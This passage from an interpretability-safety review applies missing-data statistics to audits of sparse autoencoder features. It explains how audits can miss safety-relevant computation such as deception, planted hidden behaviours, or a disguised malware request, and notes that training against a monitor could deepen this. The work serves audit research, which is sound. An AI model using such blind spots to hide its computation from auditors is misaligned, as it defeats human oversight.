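Earnings are missing at random if the chance that someone skips the question depends on things the survey did record, such as age, but not on earnings once the analyst accounts for those things. Suppose young people skip the question more often and also earn less. The average of the reported earnings is then too high. But the young people who answered earn about as much, on average, as those who didn't, so the analyst can correct the overall average by giving their answers more weight.

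Earnings are missing not at random if the chance that they are missing depends on the earnings themselves, even among people who are alike in everything the survey recorded. If the highest-earning lawyers refuse to report their earnings more often than other lawyers of the same age, giving more weight to the lawyers who answered does not make up for those who refused.

Write Y for a person's earnings, X for the characteristics the survey recorded, and R = 1 if the person reported earnings and R = 0 if not. The three cases are then

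- completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)
- at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)
- not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y after allowing for X.

Bollinger and colleagues could check which case applied because they had linked the survey to tax records, which showed what the non-respondents earned. The data were missing not at random, since people with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to report them. This had little effect on estimates of average earnings, but it biased estimates of the pay gaps by gender, race and education by more than 20% among very high and very low earners. This matters for safety auditors because they are also usually looking for something unusual, and an average can look sound while the extremes are badly wrong.

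### The same cases in an audit

In an audit, the unit is a feature instead of a person. R is 1 if the auditor has interpreted the feature and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the feature is relevant to safety, for example because it represents deception, and 0 otherwise. X is whatever the auditor can measure without understanding the feature, such as how often it fires.

Features are missing completely at random if the auditor has time to read only nine in ten and picks those at random. They are missing at random if the auditor tends to skip features that rarely fire but, among features that fire equally often, is as likely to skip a relevant one as an irrelevant one. They are missing not at random if relevant features are harder to read than irrelevant ones that fire just as rarely. For instance, a feature for strategic deception might combine several ideas and be hard to label briefly, while an equally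 rare feature for a chemical element is easy to label.

The unit can also be a token position. R is then 1 if the features reproduce the activation at that token to within some tolerance, and Y is 1 if the model is computing something relevant to safety there. This version suits reconstruction error better, because the error exists at every token but doesn't belong to any feature.

A literature search found no interpretability paper that applies Rubin's cases to SAE features or reconstruction error, so this use of them is new and untested. The closest work addresses related problems. Peng and colleagues argue that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) applies Rubin's cases to audits of AI systems, but the missing data are people's race and sex. *Which Sparse Autoencoder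 Features Are Real?* applies a statistical test to SAE features and concludes that only about 25% of the highly active ones in a layer encode task-relevant information. The test guards against features that only seem relevant, but it can't estimate how many relevant features nobody examined.

### How large the bias is

Because R is either 0 or 1, the average of Y among interpreted features is

E[Y | R = 1] = E[RY] / P(R = 1)

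The covariance of R and Y is, by definition,

Cov(R, Y) = E[RY] − P(R = 1) E[Y]

Solving the second equation for E[RY] and substituting it into the first gives

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1)

The left side is the bias, the share of relevant features among those the auditor interpreted minus their share in the whole dictionary. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, builds on this identity and emphasises that it is algebraic and holds for any finite population, however the data went missing. The bias is zero when R and Y are uncorrelated. It is negative when relevant features are less likely to be interpreted than other features, and the audit then makes the model look safer than it is.

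In an invented example, a dictionary has 10,000 features and the auditor drops 1,000 of them:

| | Features | Relevant to safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Dropped | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Whole dictionary | 10,000 | 29 | 0.29% |

The covariance is 0.0009 − 0.9 × 0.0029 = −0.00171. Dividing by 0.9 gives a bias of −0.0019, or −0.19 percentage points, which matches the difference between 0.1% and 0.29%.

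An error of 0.19 percentage points sounds negligible, but the auditor has seen only 9 of the 29 relevant features, or 31%. Losing 1,000 features at random would have left about 26 of them, or 90%. The error looks small because relevant features are rare to begin with. What the auditor needs to know is the share of relevant features that the audit caught, which depends on a ratio:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1) = P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] / E[Y] = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.29 ≈ 0.31

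The correlation between R and Y is just as misleading. In the example it is about −0.11, and with so few relevant features it could not be much stronger. Most people would call that weak, but even if the auditor had dropped all 29 relevant features, the correlation would be only −0.16.

### High coverage and rare targets

Interpreting more of the dictionary does not necessarily help. Suppose the auditor interprets 9,900 of 10,000 features and drops only 100. If 20 of the 29 relevant features are among those 100, the auditor still finds only 9. Whenever the auditor drops 29 or more features, all the relevant ones could be among them, so coverage would have to exceed 99.71% to guarantee that the auditor had interpreted even one.

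Survey researchers have learned this from some very large samples. Meng estimated that, in 2016, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large election study was about −0.005. He calculated that even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a similar failure in two surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, that overstated vaccine uptake in US states by 16 and 9 percentage points in March 2021.

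By Meng's formula, the 9,000 interpreted features in the invented dictionary are about as good as 740 chosen at random for estimating what share of features is relevant. The 9,000 are still better for finding relevant features, since a random 740 would contain only about two. Meng notes more generally that the same data can be very good for one purpose and useless for another. An auditor who has found nine worrying features can investigate them with some confidence, but can't infer from them how many others the model has.

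### Why the record cannot show which case applies

An auditor can often use the audit's own records to rule out the first of Rubin's cases, that the features are missing completely at random. If the dropped features fire less often than the interpreted ones, for example, this case probably doesn't hold. Telling missing at random from missing not at random is much harder, because the difference depends on how relevant the dropped features are, which the auditor doesn't know.

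Suppose that all 1,000 dropped features in the example fire very rarely. The auditor did interpret 250 equally rare features and found that 5 of them, or 2%, were relevant. The other 8,750 interpreted features fire more often, and 4 of those were relevant. If the loss is at random given how often a feature fires, then about 2% of the dropped features are relevant too, and the auditor can estimate that about 20 are missing. The raw count was biased, but the records contain enough information to correct it. (The correction gives only a number. It doesn't identify the 20 features.)

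If the features were not dropped at random, the 1,000 dropped ones might include no relevant features, or 100. Either way, the records would contain 1,000 blanks and 9,000 interpreted features, 9 of them relevant.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They start with any model that fits the observed data and in which the chance of being missing depends on the unseen values. They keep everything the model implies about the observed data and replace only its predictions for the missing values, using the predictions it makes for all cases with the same observed values, whether or not the rest is missing. In the resulting model the data are missing at random, and it fits exactly as well as the original because the changed predictions concern only values that were never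 observed.

One example is a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before a plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Some people answered "don't know", and analysts had to decide what to assume about them. Two estimates that assumed the answers were missing at random put the yes vote at 88.3% and 89.2%. An estimate that assumed they were not missing at random put it at 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

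Assuming that data were missing at random worked well in Slovenia but badly for US earnings, so neither that assumption nor its opposite is a safe default for an audit. The plebiscite and tax records, both from outside the surveys, showed whether the assumption held.

Trying several correction methods doesn't solve this problem. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) explains that, under mild conditions, exactly one way of filling in the gaps is both consistent with the observed data and missing at random. All sound methods that assume missing at random therefore converge on the same answer as data accumulate, whether or not the assumption is true. If three such methods agree that about 20 relevant features are missing, their agreement is no evidence that the features are missing at random.

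*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that there are exceptions, because some models restrict which variables can affect which gaps so tightly that the observed data can contradict them. But such a test only helps an auditor who has reason to believe the restrictions. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) notes that analysts can sometimes separate the two cases by assuming a particular form for the model, but that the data cannot then show whether that form is right. Auditors can do better by examining some of the discarded features or by working out how much the conclusion would change under different assumptions about them.

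Fixed cutoffs, which are common in audits, can leave no way to correct the bias. Suppose an auditor drops every feature whose automatic label scores below 0.7 for accuracy. The dropped features are missing at random by definition, because whether a feature stays in the audit depends only on a recorded score. But the auditor has interpreted none of the dropped features, and so has nothing from which to estimate how many are relevant. The correction for rare features worked only because the auditor had interpreted 250 of them.

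### What an auditor can go back to

Auditors have one large advantage over survey researchers. When someone refuses to report their earnings, the number is missing from the survey data. Within the layers that an SAE covers, the auditor has all the numbers for both the dropped features and the reconstruction error, and lacks only Y, the judgement about whether any of it matters for safety. Bollinger and colleagues needed restricted government records to learn about the people who hadn't answered, but an auditor with access to the model can examine the discarded activity at any time.

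A follow-up study will have missing values of its own, though, probably among the features that were hardest to interpret the first time. When a person finally agrees to report their earnings, researchers get a number, but an unreadable feature or a reconstruction error may be just as unreadable on a second attempt.

The formula also assumes that the auditor judged the interpreted features correctly. Meng notes that his identity for surveys likewise holds only if people's recorded answers can be trusted. Feature labels are sometimes wrong, as with the arithmetic feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers first misread. If the auditor in the example had mistaken three of the nine relevant features for harmless ones, the audit would have caught 6 of 29, or 21%, and the mistake would not show up in the coverage calculation.

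Concepts that the dictionary never learned are a bigger problem. They are like people missing from a survey's address list, who never get the chance to refuse. An unlearned concept has no feature, so it has no value of R or Y and isn't counted among the 29 relevant features in the example. An audit that interpreted all 10,000 features correctly would have zero bias according to the formula, but could still miss a dangerous computation that exists only in the reconstruction error.

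### Features are not fixed units

A feature belongs to one particular dictionary, and another dictionary may divide the same activity differently, which changes what the auditor is counting. Survey researchers don't have this difficulty with respondents, since a person counts as one respondent in any survey.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. If blue were the property relevant to safety, one in six features (17%) would be relevant in the small SAE and three in nine (33%) in the large one, even though the model is the same.

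Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, to see how real dictionaries differ. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there. Many features in the larger SAEs were also combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If an auditor drops the Einstein feature but has interpreted features for all three parts, it is unclear whether the audit has lost the concept, and so whether R should be 0 or 1.

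Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. These SAEs had dictionaries an eighth the size and were trained on a much smaller model, which may explain the difference. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that almost never recurred fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as word fragments.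 Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ. The separate runs seem to divide the same activity in different ways, so the unstable features may not be just noise. The damage tests also averaged over ordinary text, which can hide rare computation. To check whether a conclusion depends on how one dictionary divides the activity, an auditor could repeat the analysis with several dictionaries and compare the regions that the dropped features cover, instead of matching them one by one.

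The same caution applies to graphs and circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently, and found that evidence about circuits did not hold when those choices changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that an analysis can correctly identify one computation behind a behaviour while missing others that contribute to it. When that happens, even the list of things that might be missing depends on the method.

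Token positions are a steadier unit than features because the text determines them, whatever the dictionary. Engels and colleagues also found that the set of poorly reconstructed tokens changes little with dictionary size. But a single token can carry several concepts, only some of which the features capture, so one value of R per token is a crude summary. Tokens from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another, so a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different conversations. For most audits, it makes sense to count features when asking what the auditor failed to read in a given dictionary, and tokens when asking what the dictionary failed to capture.

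## What decides which computation is discarded

The size and direction of the bias depend on whether safety-relevant features are less likely than others to be interpreted, which an auditor can't determine from the audit's own records. Knowing how computation gets lost helps somewhat. If an SAE misses whatever is rare in its training data, it should miss safety concepts about as often as equally rare concepts of other kinds, and an auditor can try to correct for frequency. That correction won't be enough if the SAE misses concepts that take many forms, or behaviour that depends on a feature staying inactive.

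### Concepts that are rare in the training data

An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so the benefit of learning a feature is proportional to how often it is needed. Suppose a feature would lower the loss by 10 on every token where its concept appears. This would lower the average loss by 0.01 if the concept appears on one token in a thousand, but by only 0.000001 if it appears on one in ten million. A dictionary of fixed size will usually use an entry for the common concept, or for a finer subdivision of it, rather than for the rare one.

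O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, write that an SAE may need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar gap in an SAE trained on images. Very few of the images showed birds with purple underparts, and the SAE learned no dedicated feature for them.

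Experiments that change the training data are better evidence that rarity is the cause. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using the same models and dictionary sizes as general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance and left less linear error, the kind that missing directions tend to produce. Muhamed and colleagues continued training a general SAE on physics text selected from the web corpus it had already seen. Its features then covered many more of the rare physics tokens than the features of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus. The language model had not changed, so the missing concepts must already have been in its activations.

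Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing how the loss is averaged. They replaced the plain average with

(1/t) log(average of exp(t × loss))

which gives more weight to badly explained examples as t grows. For two examples with losses of 1 and 5, the plain average is 3, but with t = 2 the new value is about 4.65. SAEs trained this way detected rare concepts better, at some cost in how precisely their features could control the model.

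A plan to deceive an overseer is rare in ordinary text, so a general SAE may well have no feature for it. If rarity were the only cause, this feature would be no more likely to be missing than one for any equally rare concept, and features would be missing at random given frequency. But an auditor can't look up the frequency of a concept that has no feature, so they can't apply the previous section's correction for rarity. Training a specialised SAE helps only if the auditor can name the subject in advance.

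When a concept has no feature of its own, other features may still carry some information about it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that combinations of features can partly detect a concept that researchers excluded from the SAE's training. Someone might therefore find that concept by searching for it, but would not find it by reading through the list of features.

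### Unusual inputs

A dictionary can also miss a familiar concept when the surrounding text is unlike the dictionary's training data. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the MLP it imitates, and so have large errors on other data. Their scrambled malware request, where nearly every node was an error node, is an extreme case. In a milder case, Muhamed and colleagues found that an SAE trained on physics text selected by keyword did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions.

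This kind of loss is probably related to safety, because the prompts auditors care about are often unusual by design. Jailbreaks, staged temptations and long transcripts of a model using tools all differ from ordinary web text. Larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so scaling up won't remove the pattern. Auditors can at least see where the loss occurs, because they can measure the size of the error on every token.

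### The limit on active features

An SAE describes each activation with a few features, which works well when each concept takes up one direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved that it can work very badly for activity spread over many directions. They model an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning. The vector g represents what varies between passages, such as the phrasing and how the steps are divided. It is random, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature exactly aligned with each of the k directions. A TopK rule keeps K features active.

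The theorem states that the share of g's squared length that survives is, on average, at most

K / (k − 1) × (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)

Each direction holds about 1/(k − 1) of the total, and the largest of many random values exceeds a typical one only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of their number. So if K stays fixed while k grows, the share held by the K surviving directions shrinks towards zero.

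With K = 10 and 1,000 directions, the bound is 17%, and the actual recovered share is about 8%. A cue with the same squared length as the entire variable part is almost certain to survive, because all of it lies in one direction. So even with a perfect dictionary, the SAE keeps the cue and loses about 92% of everything else. Under the older penalty on the sum of strengths, the recovered share falls even faster, roughly exponentially in the number of directions.

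Ma and colleagues describe this model as intentionally simplified. Real reasoning probably doesn't vary evenly in every direction, and a real dictionary has many more features than dimensions, so some of them could represent common combinations.

They did test one prediction, that "reasoning features" would mostly turn out to track cues. They took the features that best separated reasoning from other text and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each one into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote unrelated text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't, so no feature passed every test.

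The experiments support the theorem's account of what SAEs keep, but they are weaker evidence about what SAEs lose because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning could be spread over many features that the SAE keeps.

If the theorem describes real models, whether a dictionary loses a concept depends on the concept's form as well as its frequency. A model can deceive in many ways that share few words, so deception may be more like reasoning than like the name of a city. A dictionary could then lose deception while keeping an equally rare but simpler concept, and the lost concepts would be missing not at random. This point about deception is a conjecture, since the experiments covered only reasoning.

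Raising K, an obvious remedy, can make rare features less stable when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2, raising K from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but cut the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%. The dictionary's width made little difference. With a large K, the features just inside the cutoff score almost the same as those just outside, so a small change in wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

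Some of these features may track wording, and those should disappear when the wording changes. But Huang and colleagues counted features as "rare" if they were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and left out anything rarer for lack of data. The features a safety audit looks for could be far less common. An auditor who finds a worrying feature on one transcript should test reworded versions of it before treating the feature's absence elsewhere as reassuring.

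Another weakness of TopK is that it allows the same number of active features for every input, although some inputs contain more structure than others (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). It should therefore discard the most computation on tokens where the model is doing several things at once.

### Concepts that share dimensions

Concepts in superposition overlap, which makes them harder to separate. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out the best possible SAE for a simple model of superposition. That SAE fully recovers the true features only when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Otherwise some features come out too small, which they call shrinking, and others disappear.

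In one of their examples, an activation of two numbers stores three concepts. The first concept has a number to itself. The second and third share the other number, which the second raises and the third lowers. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. The reconstruction is perfect, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal either mistake.

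It's debatable whether the SAE causes this loss. The model's later layers receive the same two numbers as the SAE, so they can't distinguish 1.0 opposed by 0.8 from 0.2 alone either.

In a second, more troubling example, three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so the activation is the same as it would be with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. It omits the remaining 0.2 of the second concept because the overlap with the first lowers the second's score to exactly zero.

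Cui and colleagues use one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder. Most current SAEs learn two separate matrices, so their encoders may correct for some of the overlap. If the effect persists, it probably adds to the problem of rarity. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models pack their less important concepts into shared dimensions. Importance here means usefulness for predicting text, so a concept could matter greatly for safety and still be stored in a shared dimension.

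### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) documented feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which has a separate feature.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate description needs both the "short" feature and the general "starts with S" feature to be active. The SAE can reconstruct the input equally well with only the "short" feature active if it adds the "starts with S" direction to that feature. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features, it recovered all four as long as they fired independently, but absorption appeared once one of them fired only in the presence of another.

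To check that the "short" feature carries the information about the first letter, they ablated it, and the model became much worse at naming the letter. They then removed only the "starts with S" component from the feature and ablated what was left, which had no significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't eliminate it.

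Absorbed activity is still in the dictionary, but under another feature. An auditor who monitors a single "deception" feature might miss a kind of deception common enough to have its own feature, though an auditor who read every active feature would see it. General concepts with several recognisable subtypes are the most vulnerable to absorption, and many safety concepts have such subtypes. Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the right answers are known, but absorption may be more or less frequent for deception.

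### Concepts spread over several dimensions or layers

Some concepts may not fit into one direction. For instance, if a model stored the days of the week as points around a circle, the circle would need two dimensions. An SAE could cover the circle with features that each respond to part of it, and many ways of dividing it would work equally well. No single feature would represent the whole concept, so an auditor reading the features one at a time might discard each as weak or unclear.

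Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this idea on artificial data, with known features confined to a few dimensions. SAEs from different training runs found the same region of activation space but didn't recover the individual features. In GPT-2, too, the features that didn't recur between runs occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones.

A concept can also be spread over layers if the model builds it up gradually. Cross-layer transcoders help only partly, because each of their features still reads from a single layer. We don't know whether safety concepts are more spread out than others. It seems plausible for complicated ones such as strategic deception, for the same reason that the TopK theorem might apply to them.

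### Attention patterns and silent features

Attribution graphs lose some computation no matter how good their dictionary is, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed. Attention depends on products of activations at two positions, so the influences of separate features on it aren't additive. Fixing the patterns makes the input to each feature a sum of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with fixed attention patterns using a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by another that breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces that answer to the earlier "Sally" token. The model probably attends to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this matching step. They say that in many such cases the fixed patterns make their graphs "essentially useless".

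Further manual investigation of the multiple-choice question about World War II found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that they played a crucial role. So the dictionary contained the relevant concept, and only its role was missing from the graph. An auditor who traced the graph back from "B" would have missed these features, but could have found them by reading the features on every answer option.

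A model in a long conversation would probably use attention to find its instructions or a phrase suggesting it is being tested. A graph could show that the phrase affected the answer without showing how the model picked it out. However, attention may matter just as much for harmless behaviour as for dangerous behaviour.

Inactive features are more closely connected with safety, because a failure is often something the model didn't do, such as refuse a request. To learn how Haiku suppresses its "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined the features active on at least one of them. This method works only when the auditor can guess which contrast matters. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that would become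 active if a single active feature were ablated.

A similar problem arises when researchers study connections across the whole dictionary instead of one prompt at a time. Many of these connections are meaningless, and one way to filter them is to keep only pairs of features that fire together. But a feature that always suppresses another never fires alongside it, so this filter would delete the most reliable suppression in the model. If a model misbehaves by switching off a feature for refusal or honesty, the filter would remove the connection an auditor needs to see.

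### What people can name

After the dictionary and the graph have each left out some of the computation, people and labelling models choose which of the remaining features to keep. They usually judge a feature by the examples that activate it most strongly, which favours features whose examples have something obvious in common.

*AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, uses a typical set of filters in one of its tools. The tool gives an AI auditor SAE features from 50 prompts, keeping the 50 strongest at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards any marked as low-level or syntactic, and drops whole positions where the active features don't form a coherent group.

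These are reasonable ways to shorten a long list, and the researchers tuned the coherence threshold on separate data. But a feature for test-question formatting could easily look syntactic, and a position where the model is both solving a problem and estimating whether it is being watched could look incoherent.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to diagnose a 16,384-feature SAE from Gemma-2-9B to find out how often automatic labels fail. Three language models had each labelled every feature. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the other features.

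| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a shared topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Labels miss a shared pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts put nearly half the features in the "no coherent pattern" group. On a reference set of 233 features, a rule based only on automatic scores and similar measures identified only 10% of the incoherent features and labelled 58% of them well explained, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. The totals in the table are rough, because the classifier's labels often disagreed with the reference set. One researcher judged the features in the reference set, with help from a language model.

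Some features in the large "no coherent pattern" group may represent real concepts. The experts saw 20 examples of each feature, and a concept that takes many forms could look like noise in so small a sample. One expert rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then accepted it after noticing that the examples included phrases like "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the label first had swayed the expert, so it is unclear whether the pattern was real. They also say that features with several meanings, or whose meaning lies in their effect on the output, may need their own category.

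Labels that are each accurate can also mislead when read together. One feature in the study fired on words that begin with "sta", except "state", which a second feature covered. An expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two features.

Labelling seems the filter most likely to make the loss of a feature depend directly on its safety relevance, because complicated concepts are harder to name than simple ones that are just as rare. The evidence is indirect, since neither study compared safety features with other features of the same frequency.

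### Pruning by average effect

Attribution graphs rank nodes by their influence on one output. To describe the whole model, researchers have to average that influence over a dataset, which gives more weight to whatever matters on typical text.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers measured how much this kind of pruning can remove. They rewrote a one-layer model as a set of direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then estimated how much removing each connection would change the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest estimated effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

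Both figures are averages, which can hide rare effects. A connection that changes the prediction by 5 nats on one token in ten million has an average effect of 0.0000005 nats, so it would rank below a connection that changes every prediction by 0.000001 nats. If a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger, this ranking could discard the mechanism responsible, even though it is decisive when the trigger appears. An auditor can reduce this risk by computing the effects on the suspicious transcripts.

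### The case that most of the loss is harmless

The same study is also good evidence that much of what auditors discard is noise. Representing many concepts in few dimensions creates accidental connections between them. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Pruning by effect ranks this connection lower and sensible continuations higher. Even so, the researchers estimate that tens of per cent of the connections are helpful.

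Many dropped features also look unimportant. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, removing unstable features, which rarely recur between training runs, did little damage. Of the automatic descriptions of these features, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes unstable features as rare or context-specific, so an auditor who drops them also drops many rare features. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from highly reproducible features and trained it further, some of those features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

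Some of the discarded part may come from the SAE and not from the model's computation. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. One SAE design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. In such a case, a smaller error doesn't mean that less has been lost. Korznikov and colleagues also cite research in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, so an auditor would lose nothing if features like these were discarded.

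More generally, computation that strongly drives behaviour must have a large effect somewhere, so it should be easier to find than computation that barely matters. The planted dessert advertisement fits this argument, since the original dictionary missed it but an SAE trained on the reconstruction error recovered it. The argument is strongest when the auditor can trigger the behaviour, and weaker when the behaviour needs conditions nobody has tried or results from hundreds of small contributions that each rank low. Training a model against a monitor could also make the loss of important computation worse.

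A discarded part that is mostly noise can still contain most of the features that matter, as in the previous section's invented dictionary.

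## Whether audits miss computation that matters for safety

To find out whether an audit missed something, researchers need to know what was there to find. They can plant a behaviour in a model, pick a property that people can label by hand, such as harmful intent, or start from something the model visibly did, such as refusing a request. Studies have used all three approaches. Some found that SAEs and transcoders lost computation that matters for safety, and others traced bad behaviour to readable features.

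### Refusals without a visible cause

The clearest published failure involves the disguised malware request mentioned earlier, for an office macro that searches for passwords. Ameisen and colleagues could see refusal features active on the tokens that open the model's reply, but the error nodes on the prompt hid what had activated those features.

The graph therefore showed that the model was refusing but not how it had recognised the request as harmful. An auditor needs to know how it did so to judge how robust the refusal is. Another disguise may also fail if the model unscrambled and understood the words, but a slightly better one might succeed if the model reacted to one legible word.

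The researchers chose this single prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. Auditors can also see this failure, since a graph full of error nodes explains very little. A dictionary that has a plausible feature in place of the right one is more dangerous, and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a case of this in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model.

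Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in such models by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer, one on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features.

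The chat SAE had a feature close to the refusal direction. Removing that feature reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to approximate the direction better than this one feature did. The web SAE's closest feature seemed to represent harm in general. It fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing it had less effect on refusals.

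An auditor with only the web SAE could easily have mistaken this feature for the one behind refusals, and would have had little warning from the standard scores. On chat data, the web SAE recovered 95.1% of the loss and explained 75% of the variance, compared with 96.2% and 81% for the chat SAE.

The likely cause is that web text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions to an assistant. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data with activations from the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on web text with activations from the chat model.

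So the missing feature was a fault of one dictionary, not of SAEs in general. The experiment used one very small model, an older SAE design and a single SAE for each dataset. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries differ considerably between training runs, so a success on one dictionary deserves as much caution as a miss.

### Harmful intent before and after reconstruction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much information about harmful intent an SAE loses. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts with harmful intent. Probes are simple classifiers that detect a chosen property from activations. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing.

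They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capitals.

Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the original activations reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

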